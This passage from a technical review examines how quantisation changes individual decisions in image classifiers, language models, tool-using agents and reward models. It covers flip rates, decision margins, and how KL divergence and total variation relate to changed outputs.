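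Hu and colleagues also found that testing on ordinary images can underestimate the flip rate in use. An 8-bit version of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, changed 14 of 10,000 labels on the standard test images but 542 with artificial fog added. The fog probably reduces the margins by making the digits harder to tell apart.

### Which images change

Research on this question began with compression in general. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained groups of 30 networks and recorded the label each group gave each image most often. An image counted as affected if this label differed between the compressed and uncompressed groups. They mainly studied pruning, which sets some weights to zero, but also included quantisation.

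Eighty-five volunteers examined 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Of the affected images, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label in the data set (20% against 9%). Blur and similar defects were about equally common in both groups. Many of the affected images thus have more than one defensible label, and would probably have nearly tied scores. This last point is an inference, because Hooker and colleagues compared labels and did not measure the margins between scores.

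Hooker and colleagues' counts for quantisation are harder to interpret because they trained a separate group of networks for each compression method. Fixed-point 8-bit quantisation affected 2,093 of about 50,000 images, but 16-bit floating point, which is far more precise, affected almost as many (2,019, or 4%). In Rane's experiments, which compared each network with its own converted version, 16-bit floating point changed at most 0.33% of labels. Most of the roughly 2,000 images in Hooker and colleagues' counts therefore probably reflect differences between training runs.

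The same caution applies to their finding that compression harms some classes more than others. With 1,000 classes and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 classes would appear affected by chance alone. The 16-bit networks had 58, the fixed-point 8-bit networks had 119, and networks with 90% of their weights pruned had 637. Quantisation to 8 bits therefore seems to affect classes unevenly, but much less than heavy pruning does.

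### A boundary can move without changing a test label

Kiseleva's experiment on handwritten digits used a network with one hidden layer. The table shows a slice along the two directions in which the digit images vary most.

| Bits | Test labels changed | Median shift of the boundary | Grid points changed on the slice | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0.002 | 0.6% | 0.428 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.029 | 9.5% | 0.970 |
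| 3 | 2.2% | 0.089 | 32.2% | 0.985 |
| 2 | 11.3% | 0.195 | 59.3% | 0.986 |

At 8 bits, no test image changed label, although the boundary map changed. The Jaccard distance between the full-precision and 8-bit maps was 0.428, which means that they share about 73% of their boundary cells if both have the same number. The labels held because most images were much farther from the boundary than it moved. In the full-precision network, nine tenths of the test images were at least 0.18 from the boundary by Kiseleva's estimate, about 90 times the median shift at 8 bits. At 2 bits, the median shift was larger than 0.18.

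The Jaccard distance J depends heavily on how fine the grid is. Suppose a slice contains a single, almost vertical boundary, which moves sideways by 1% of the slice's width, so that 1% of the slice changes label. On a grid 10 cells wide, the boundary stays in the same cell in about nine rows out of ten, and J is about 0.18. With 50 cells, it moves to a new cell in half the rows and J is 0.67. With 100 cells or more, it moves to a new cell in every row and J is 1.

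A distance of 0.97 may therefore mean only that most of the boundary has moved by more than a cell, not that the network has changed drastically. After that, J can hardly rise further, which would explain why it barely changed between 4 and 2 bits while the share of changed test labels rose from 0.2% to 11.3%. The CIFAR-10 maps used a coarse grid with a width of 16, so their values are not comparable with those for digits.

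The share of grid points that change label depends less on cell size, but it is measured on artificial images. At 4 bits, it was more than 40 times the flip rate on real digits, presumably because much of the slice lies between or beyond the real images, where the network was never trained to separate the classes clearly.

Kiseleva also moved the weights gradually from one bit width to the next to see where the map reorganised. In the three steps examined, this happened where the regions of three classes meet. The three classes have almost equal scores at such points, so a small error can change which regions touch. The result comes from a single slice of one small network.

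### Choosing the number of bits by tolerance

Kiseleva turned these measurements into a rule for choosing a bit width. The engineer sets tolerances, tests each bit width on a calibration set, and chooses the lowest bit width that meets every tolerance. The basic version limits the loss of accuracy and the flip rate. The boundary-aware version also limits the Jaccard distance and the ratio of the median boundary shift to the median distance from the boundary, and requires the boundary to keep roughly the same direction near the calibration images. The table shows the average results on held-out images with only the weights quantised.

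| Data set | Bits, basic rule | Flip rate | Bits, boundary-aware rule | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 0.94% | 8 | 0.22% |
| MNIST | 3 | 3.47% | 4 | 1.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 6.77% | 5 | 1.70% |
| CIFAR-10 subset | 6 | 3.67% | 8 | 0.83% |

The stricter rule reduced flips by a factor of three to four on all four data sets, but it did so by using more bits, which doubled the memory needed for the digits network's weights. A lower limit on the flip rate alone would also have led to more bits, without requiring gradients or maps. The comparison does not show whether the boundary measurements lead to a better choice than that simpler rule.

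Kiseleva also reports that the relative boundary shift on the calibration set correlates with the held-out flip rate, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.98. Both quantities rise as bits are removed, so a high correlation across bit widths is almost inevitable. A more useful test would be whether the boundary shift can distinguish between two networks with the same number of bits.

When Kiseleva rounded the activations as well, no quantised version of the CIFAR-10 network met all the tolerances. In such cases, the rule selects the version that comes closest to meeting them. The engineer can accept that version, loosen the tolerances or try another quantisation method.

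Rane proposes a check that needs less computation. It compares labels on the 200 training images with the smallest probability gaps and rejects the converted network if any label changes. The check caught all 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of the test labels and gave no false alarms for the 27 exact conversions. Choosing images with small gaps makes the check more sensitive. For example, one 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed 51 of these 200 labels but only 10 of 200 randomly chosen ones. However, 200 random images still caught 95% of the 40 networks, so the practical advantage for image classifiers was small. The selected images had a clearer advantage in ranking the networks by flip rate.

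### Rounding that protects near-ties

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid value minimises the error in that weight, but not necessarily the combined effect of the errors on the scores. Kiseleva therefore tried two methods that decide for each weight whether to round up or down. The first keeps the quantised network's scores close to the original ones on 4,096 calibration images. The second, boundary-aware rounding, adds a penalty for changing the margin between the two leading classes on images where that margin is small.

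The results on the CIFAR-10 subset were mixed. At 6 bits, both methods changed 3.28% of all labels and 16.42% of those in the lowest fifth, slightly fewer than rounding to the nearest value did. The boundary penalty made no difference to either rate.

At 4 bits, the penalty lowered the Jaccard distance from 0.457 to 0.435. In the lowest fifth of images, it lowered the share whose two leading classes changed order from 36.00% to 35.58%, a difference of five images out of 1,200 (400 in each of three runs). Boundary-aware rounding also caused more flips overall than the first method and was less accurate than ordinary rounding. At 3 bits, it was the most accurate of the three methods, at 51.2%, but had the highest Jaccard distance and the most flips in the lowest fifth.

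With three training runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The penalty may also target too few images, since at 3 bits more than half of all flips lie outside the lowest fifth.

### Why quantisation-aware training can change many labels

On the CIFAR-10 subset, a 4-bit network that Kiseleva had trained while simulating the rounding of both weights and activations passed the basic rule, but it labelled 16.7% of the images differently from the original network. Ordinary 4-bit rounding changed 11.8% of the labels, but it kept activations at full precision.

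The training procedure rewards correct answers, but accuracy stays the same when as many labels become correct as become wrong. A network that is wrong on nearly half of its images can change many labels this way. Kiseleva's procedure also rewarded the network for reproducing the original scores, but this was evidently not enough to preserve the labels.

Some of these flips may have nothing to do with quantisation, since any further training moves the decision boundary. Training the full-precision network for the same number of additional steps would show how many labels change from further training alone.

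Hu and colleagues found that quantisation-aware training generally reduces flips. This is compatible with Kiseleva's finding because the two studies used different reference networks. Hu and colleagues trained a network with simulated rounding and compared it with its own quantised version. Kiseleva compared the quantised network with the network as it was before quantisation-aware training. An engineer replacing a network already in use needs Kiseleva's comparison, because it counts the changes that users will notice.

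Training on the flipped inputs does not solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues made four quantised versions of a ResNet-20 classifier for CIFAR-10, and 536 test images changed label in at least one of them. They then added these images to the training data, continued training and quantised the network again. This time 480 images changed label, 380 of them for the first time. Retraining had removed most of the original flips, but the boundary now passed close to other images.

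## Language models: from small score changes to changed answers

A language model chooses among all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, whereas the image classifiers in the previous section chose among ten or a thousand classes. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Under greedy decoding, it adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats. A flip occurs when the quantised model and the original give the highest score to different tokens after the same preceding text. The original usually has 16-bit weights, which count as full precision in this field. On a multiple-choice question, the classes are the answer options.

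### Changed answers at level accuracy

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with versions quantised by six methods, using seven question-answering and text-completion tests. In the main comparison, the quantised models' accuracy differed from the originals' by 0 to 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which used 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused very few changes.

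Dutta and colleagues call these changes "flips", but they count only changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A change from one wrong answer to another is also a label flip in the sense used so far, and including such changes would raise their counts by 19% on the HellaSwag test and 43% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Dutta and colleagues describe themselves as the first to identify the phenomenon in compressed models, but Hooker and colleagues had studied changed labels in compressed image classifiers in 2019. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, also mentions a 2021 study that measured a flip rate in compressed versions of the language model BERT.

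Accuracy can hold even when many answers change, although any change to a right answer makes it wrong and a changed wrong answer may land on another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the two leading options, which is smaller when the answer is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the gap on MMLU averaged 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. In one 4-bit version, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed.

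The different rates are only part of the explanation. Suppose the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Then 30 right answers become wrong, and about 53 wrong answers change. If each of those 53 switched at random to one of the other three options, only about 18 would become right, and accuracy would fall by about 1.2 points.

When a wrong answer is near a tie, the right option is often in second place. Define the right option's lead as its score minus the highest score among the other options, so that the answer is right when the lead is positive. A small shift can only change whether an answer is right if the lead is close to zero, and usually about as many leads are just below zero as just above. If the shifts go up as often as down, roughly equal numbers of questions cross in each direction, however many options there are. *QuantiBias* (2026) contains a similar calculation for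 biased answers, in which the net change grows with the square of the rounding step. The number of flips grows in proportion to the step itself, as the next sections show. Removing one bit doubles the step, so while the errors are small, it roughly doubles the flips and quadruples the change in accuracy, which starts out much smaller.

This balance does not hold when the changes are large. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, changed 36.4% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones in the 34-billion-weight Yi model. If more than about 60% of the original answers were right, accuracy must have fallen, even if every changed wrong answer became right.

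Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, measure the opposite of a flip. Their "correctness agreement" is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. If both models are 60% accurate, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is related to Dutta and colleagues' count as follows:

changes between right and wrong = accuracy before + accuracy after − 2 · agreement

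An agreement of 50% is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. If both are 60%, it means that 20% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Like Dutta and colleagues' count, agreement also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Rababah and colleagues quantised four models with 3 to 8 billion weights to between 8 and 2 bits, and found that behaviour usually changed even when accuracy held steady.

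### Two measures of changed probabilities

Developers often report how far the quantised model's probabilities have moved instead of counting flips. Let p(v) be the original model's probability for token v and q(v) the quantised model's. The two most useful measures are total variation (TV) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

TV = ½ · Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

KL = Σ_v p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 to 1. KL is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the original ones. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit.

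Suppose the original model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "sofa", 0.40 to "mat" and 0.10 to "chair" as the next word. The table shows three possible shifts of different sizes.

| Sofa | Mat | Chair | TV | KL | Leading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0020 | sofa |
| 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0080 | mat |
| 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0323 | mat |

Each time the shift doubles, the total variation distance (TV) doubles and the KL divergence roughly quadruples. The predicted word changes from "sofa" to "mat" once "sofa" has lost more than 0.05 in probability to "mat", which is half of its original lead. Felicio proves that the predicted word cannot change while TV is below half of this lead. A larger TV does not guarantee a change, because probability can also move between other words without affecting which word is most likely.

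Felicio tested how these measures relate to flips in 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations included several kinds of quantisation, setting weights to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. The tests used five text collections, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU and Wikipedia articles. The original and altered models received the same preceding text at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing, so an early flip cannot affect later comparisons.

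### From near-ties to a flip rate

The flip rate depends mostly on how many positions have a margin near zero and how far the margins move. The density of margins at zero, ρ(0), is the share of positions per unit of margin just above a tie. If ρ(0) is 0.15, about 3% of positions have a margin below 0.2.

Suppose first that every margin shifts by exactly 0.2, half of them up and half down. Only the 3% of positions with a margin below 0.2 can flip, and only if their margin falls. Half of them flip, so the flip rate is 1.5%. In practice the shifts have different sizes, but the same reasoning applies to each size, and averaging over them gives

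flip rate ≈ ρ(0) · (mean absolute shift in margin) / 2

The formula assumes that upward and downward shifts are equally common, that their size does not depend on the margin, and that they are small enough for the density to be roughly constant over the range they cover. For reward models, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) assumes more specifically that each shift follows a normal distribution.

Felicio's measurements support the formula. Across 372 altered models, a median of 50.4% of the shifts among tokens with small margins were towards the boundary. The actual flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the text collection. Part of this agreement comes from errors that cancel. The formula counts only cases in which the second token overtakes the first, and these made up a median of 87% of the flips. In the rest, a token from third place or lower took the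 lead.

16-bit arithmetic also rounds the scores, which can distort the measured density of margins at zero. In the original model, a median of 1.16% of tokens had an exact tie for the highest score. Felicio therefore recomputed the scores with 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer before measuring margins.

The formula also explains why quantisation can change one behaviour but not another. *QuantiBias* reports that quantised models kept refusing harmful requests while their open-ended answers became more biased. The proposed reason is that training reinforces refusals directly and gives them wide margins, so rounding errors can change few of them.

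### Why flips grow with the square root of KL

The flip rate is proportional to the average shift in margin, and KL is proportional to the square of that shift, as in the table. The flip rate therefore grows with the square root of KL, so quadrupling KL should double the flip rate.

Because the flip rate scales roughly with the square root of KL, when developers report a reduction in KL, the flip rate will probably have fallen by a smaller proportion. Felicio compared Google's 4-bit Gemma 3 models, made by quantisation-aware training, with versions made by post-training quantisation. With quantisation-aware training, KL was 0.29 to 0.57 times as large, and the flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as large. This is about what the relation predicts, since the square roots of 0.29 and 0.57 are 0.54 and 0.75.

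The factor that converts √KL into a flip rate ranges from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text. An average KL of 0.01 can therefore mean a flip rate anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7%. Felicio traced most of this variation to averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root.

For example, suppose two texts each have 100 tokens. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01. In the second, four tokens have a KL of 0.25 and the rest have a KL of zero. The average KL is 0.01 in both. But the average square root of the KL, which follows the flip rate more closely, is 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second, so the second should have about a fifth as many flips. GSM8K resembles the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked calculation and a few tokens account for most of the change.

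Within one model and text, KL almost always ranks compression methods correctly. Across different models and texts, KL was lower for the version with more flips in 10.8% of pairs, counting only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. For TV, the figure was 1.3%.

### Why total variation is close to the flip rate

Felicio found that the flip rate divided by the average TV had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered models. An average TV of 0.02 therefore means roughly 2% of tokens change.

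The reason is easiest to see when only two tokens compete. If the margin is g, the leading token has probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A small shift s in the margin changes P by P(1 − P) · |s|, and this change is the TV. The factor P(1 − P) is the slope of P, so adding it up over all margins gives the total rise in P, from ½ at a tie to 1 at a very large margin. The sum is ½. If the margins are evenly spread with density ρ(0), the average TV is

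ρ(0) · (mean absolute shift in margin) / 2

which is the formula for the flip rate. Tokens far from a tie contribute TV without flipping, and tokens close to one flip after only a small change in probability. With evenly spread margins, the two effects cancel exactly.

Real margins are usually densest near zero rather than evenly spread, which raises the ratio of flips to TV. But other tokens also exchange probability, which adds TV without affecting the two leading tokens and so lowers the ratio. These two effects largely cancelled out on the texts that Felicio studied, but they may not on other texts. The mathematical limit that TV places on flips is much looser, and the altered models reached a median of only 16% of it.

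### Where the two relations fail

The square-root relation holds up to a KL of about 0.25, which covers the 5- to 8-bit models and most 4-bit models. At 2 bits, 94% to 100% of tokens flipped and the average KL was 8 to 18. The flip rate had almost reached its maximum, so it could no longer grow with √KL. TV also has a maximum, and the ratio of flips to TV stayed within 25% of its usual value.

Felicio registered predictions in advance for a new text collection of Python programs. For eight models from the original study, the ratio of flips to TV was between 0.98 and 1.05, as predicted. The predictions about how to convert KL into flips mostly failed. In a second test with three new models, two fell below the predicted range on code. Mistral-Nemo had a median ratio of 0.91, and Granite's 0.987 narrowly missed the lower limit of 0.99. When Felicio used one text collection to predict flips on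 another, TV was still more accurate than KL, with a median error of 9.5 to 15.6% compared with 34 to 53%.

The network in *Sirius-Tiamat* chooses among named options instead of writing text, and removing layers from it caused a much larger failure. On questions like those in training, the median ratio was 0.92 for rounding but 0.07 for removing layers. Removing layers flattened the probabilities without changing most decisions. If a margin shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the leading option's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62 and TV is 0.26, but the answer stays the same. On unfamiliar questions, the ratio for rounding rose to 1.83. Far more of these questions were near a tie, with 59% having a margin below 1, compared with 4% of the familiar ones.

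Anyone who can run both models on the intended task can count flips with no more work than calculating TV or KL. The conversions are mainly useful for interpreting numbers that others have published.

### How well the margin predicts which answers flip

The original model's confidence helps identify the answers at risk, which a flip rate alone does not. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a decision model gave its leading option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. These questions accounted for 98 to 100% of the flips in two 8-bit versions and 86 to 90% in two 4-bit versions. The concentration weakens with coarser rounding, as it did for images. No 8-bit version changed an answer in which the original model was more than 87% confident, but one 4-bit version changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which it was at least 90% confident.

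The pattern also appears in tests of social bias. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantised models on 13 data sets. Up to 21% of the responses changed between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Hua and colleagues also altered the models' uncertainty through further training, and interpret the results as evidence that uncertainty causes the changes.

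*Sirius-Tiamat* tests the margin more directly. The full-precision margin separated flipped from unflipped items with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.99, depending on how the network had been compressed. The study also tests a formula for the margin after compression. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed this formula in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026) and used it to predict flip rates for 16 language models:

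new margin ≈ c · (old margin) + b

They found that c was usually below 1, so margins usually shrink. This makes flips more likely because a smaller random error is enough to change the answer. Shrinkage alone cannot flip an answer, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive, but a negative offset b can flip a small margin on its own.

*Sirius-Tiamat* fits the line to half the items and predicts the flip rate of the other half. The scatter is the standard deviation of the margins around the line.

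| Change to the network | c | b | Scatter | Actual flips | Predicted flips | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| 6 bits | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.98 |
| 4 bits | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| 3 bits | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.78 |
| Top 4 layers removed | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 0.98 |
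| Top 8 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% | 0.91 |

For rounding, the median error of the prediction was at most 1.3 percentage points. If the scatter is normally distributed, an item with a margin of 2 has an 11% chance of flipping at 4 bits and a 39% chance at 3 bits. When layers were removed, the prediction was far too high, although the original margin still ranked the items well. A single line with uniform scatter evidently doesn't describe how small margins change when layers are removed.

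The values of c for rounding are close to 1, so this network's margins moved down by a roughly constant amount instead of shrinking in proportion. That seems to conflict with Felicio's finding that shifts go up and down equally often. The difference may come from how each study measures the margin. Felicio follows the same two tokens before and after rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* compares the original leader with whichever rival is strongest after rounding, and random errors raise the highest of several rival scores on average. If two rivals both score 1 and each moves up or down by 0.5 at random, the higher score averages 1.25. The stored margins also had a ceiling of about 9.2, which hides increases in the largest ones. Either effect would produce a negative b from symmetric errors.

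*HiFA4* (2026) also provides evidence that margins narrow. It describes a 4-bit method for the attention calculation, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens. Simple 4-bit rounding reduced the margins even on questions that every version answered correctly, so an accuracy test would not have shown the loss.

The margin also doesn't measure how sensitive an input is to rounding. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so some texts are hard for many methods. The size of the original model's internal values partly predicted which texts these were.

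### One changed token and a changed answer

In a multiple-choice test, one flip changes the answer, but flips and changed answers are much less closely related in longer texts. If each token has an independent 1% chance of flipping, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no flips. Flips tend to cluster, so the real chance is higher, but many answers will still differ somewhere. After the first difference, the two models continue from different texts and may diverge further.

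"The total is 12" and "That makes 12" differ from the first word but give the same answer, whereas a single changed digit makes the answer wrong. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which uses more bits at uncertain steps, therefore records numbers and arithmetic operators separately from ordinary words.

In Felicio's example, two ways of setting weights to zero in a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K and almost the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. The flip rate measures how closely a model imitates the original, but the number of mistakes depends on which tokens change.

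Longer reasoning may create more chances for a changed token to alter the final answer. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, 12 to 30% of the GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong after 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation, compared with 2 to 4% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. However, GSM8K was also harder for these models, and harder questions have more near-ties even when the answer is short, so difficulty may explain some of the difference.

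Very coarse rounding can also prevent a model from finishing. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* that models with 2-bit weights often repeated themselves, delayed answering or reached the length limit. Comparing single tokens after the same text would not reveal this.

In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model accepts them up to the first disagreement. Under greedy decoding, each flip between the two models causes a token to be rejected. Felicio used total variation distance (TV) to predict the acceptance rate in working software, with average errors of 1.1 to 2.4%.

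### Quantised agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling software tools. It can often correct a mistake at a later step, so many of its decisions can change without affecting the success rate. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* using τ²-bench, a test in which agents help simulated customers of a shop or a telephone company. They tested ten combinations of model and setting, with 456 attempts at each precision. Quantising the weights to 4 bits did not significantly change the success rate in any of them.

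One agent nevertheless made many more mistakes during its tasks after quantisation. In the telephone setting, the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model tried to use tools it did not have 649 times with 16-bit weights (19.5% of its tool calls) and 1,646 times with 4-bit weights (38.3%). Almost all of these tools exist but belong to the customer, such as the switch for a phone's airplane mode. Only three of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never tried to use. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantisation amplifies a model's existing failures and creates almost no new ones.

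This conclusion is broader than the evidence for it, since the error rate rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations. One used the Gemma model described above, and the other used a Qwen 3.5 model, whose error rate rose from 0.26% to 1.21%. The original error rate also did not predict the increase well. A second Gemma model started at 19.3%, almost the same as the first, but its rise to 23.1% was not significant.

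Counting new tool names is also a weak test for new failures, because the agents used only 24 unavailable names in total and the 16-bit agent tried nearly all of them in 649 calls. The names kept almost the same relative frequencies, with a correlation of 0.97, which is stronger evidence that the failures were not new. But the results by task are evidence against this. Jang and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by their original error rate, and the error rate rose by 17 to 18 percentage points in each third, including the one where the agent had originally made the fewest of these mistakes.

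Jang and colleagues attribute the increase to flips of nearly tied decisions, but they could not check this because they did not record the probabilities. The explanation is also incomplete, because if the rounding errors are symmetric, they are as likely to correct a narrowly wrong decision as to overturn a narrowly correct one. For mistakes to double, there must have been many more narrowly correct decisions than narrowly wrong ones, or the rounding errors must have favoured the unavailable tools.

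The evidence for why the success rate held steady is stronger. τ²-bench allows ten failed calls in each attempt. Quantisation raised the average number of failed calls from 1.45 to 3.64, which left most attempts well below the limit, and the share of attempts that succeeded after at least one failed call was 55% at both precisions. When Jang and colleagues used the recorded attempts to estimate success rates under a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. The larger gap is a projection, because an agent might behave differently under a stricter limit.

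They also tested showing the agent its list of tools after each failed call and asking it to correct the mistake. With this feedback, the 4-bit agent's calls to unavailable tools fell from 1,646 to 82, and its success rate rose from 65.4% to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit agent's 66.7% without the feedback.

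## Reward models: margins measured against rounding noise

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a possible answer, usually from a language model, and returns a single score. The higher the score, the more likely people are to prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose the best of several answers. The reward model has to score every candidate, so quantisation can save a lot of computation. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, a reward model with 70 billion weights ran at 8 bits to judge sets of eight answers.

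### How two scores become a label

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe how developers usually build a reward model. They copy a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, training fits the formula

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

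Only the difference between the scores matters, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out.

Comparing two answers is therefore a two-class classification, with classes "A is better" and "B is better", and the margin is |r_A − r_B|. If A scores 3.1 and B scores 2.5, the label is A, the margin is 0.6 and the formula gives A a 65% chance of being preferred. The label flips if the quantised model gives B the higher score.

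### 119 changed decisions and almost the same accuracy

*The Vulnerability Window*, a November 2026 preprint by Omkar Shewale, Deepak Kumar and Divakar Kumar Yadav, measures how often this happens. They tested eight reward models, six from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series whose models have 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and two from the GRM family. They also tested three generative judges, which are ordinary language models that name the better answer in words.

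They rounded the weights to 4 bits in four ways. INT4-RTN rounds each weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid. NF4 and FP4 use grids with more values near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ rounds them so that each layer's outputs on sample data stay close to the originals. They did not apply GPTQ to the GRM models, which leaves 30 combinations of reward model and method.

The test used the 2,985 answer pairs in RewardBench, each with one answer known to be better. Nearly half of the pairs test reasoning, for instance by pairing a correct program with one that contains a bug.

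The clearest result is for Llama-3.2-1B, a Skywork model with a billion weights. Quantising it to NF4 changed its decisions on 119 of 2,985 pairs (3.99%). Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by one pair, or 0.03 percentage points. Because there are only two labels, every changed decision falls into one of these two groups.

Quantisation changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of the reward models' decisions, with fewer changes in larger models. Under FP4, the share of changed decisions in the Skywork models fell steadily from 12.3% at 0.6 billion weights to 1.4% at 8 billion.

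GPTQ changed 9.18% of Llama-3.2-1B's decisions and lowered its accuracy by 4.22 points, so about 200 decisions got worse and 74 got better. Flip rates may be higher on harder tests, which probably contain more near-ties. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench.

### The chance of a flip under Gaussian noise

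Shewale and colleagues divide the margin by the noise scale ν, the standard deviation of the change in margin that quantisation causes, because the size of a margin means little on its own.

Let m be the original score difference r_A − r_B, and suppose that quantisation adds a random error ε to it:

new difference = m + ε

Assume that ε follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ν. If m is positive, the label flips when ε is below −m. Dividing by ν turns this into the chance that a standard normal variable is below −m/ν, written Φ(−m/ν). The same argument applies in reverse if m is negative, so

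P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/ν)

| Margin ÷ noise scale | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.0013 |

The chance falls much faster than under the Chebyshev bound of Sakr and colleagues, which would still allow 0.056 at a ratio of 3.

For the smallest Skywork model, ν on RewardBench was 1.58 under NF4 and 2.31 under INT4-RTN. A comparison with a margin of 3 therefore has about a 3% chance of flipping under NF4 and a 10% chance under INT4-RTN.

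Shewale and colleagues call the range of margins below 2ν the vulnerability window. It contained 88.9% to 100% of the flips, depending on the model and method. The window is more useful when it contains fewer of the comparisons. For the 8-billion-weight model under NF4, it contained all the flips and 7.0% of the comparisons. For the smallest model under FP4, it contained 95.6% of the flips but also 64.1% of the comparisons, so it excluded little more than a third of them.

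Vector search systems, which find stored items close to a query by comparing distances, show the same pattern when their data is compressed. Each comparison determines which of two items is closer, and its margin is the difference between the two distances. In *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, Xiao and Cao (2026) found that with one 2-bit code, 48.6% of the comparisons flipped when the margin was below a quarter of the noise scale. None of the 309 comparisons with a margin above five times the noise scale flipped.

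### Where the formula goes wrong

To test the formula, Shewale and colleagues measured ν on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicted the flip rate on the other half by averaging Φ(−|m|/ν). The prediction was too high for all 30 combinations of reward model and method. The table shows 16 of them.

| Reward model | NF4, actual | NF4, predicted | INT4-RTN, actual | INT4-RTN, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
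| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 7.5% | 11.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-1B | 3.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 12.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| Skywork Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 3.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3.0% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 6.9% |

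In these 16 cases the formula predicted 1.3 to 2.5 times the actual number of flips. Most of the excess came from decisions that were originally correct. For originally wrong decisions, the prediction was within 20% of the actual number in 19 of the 30 cases.

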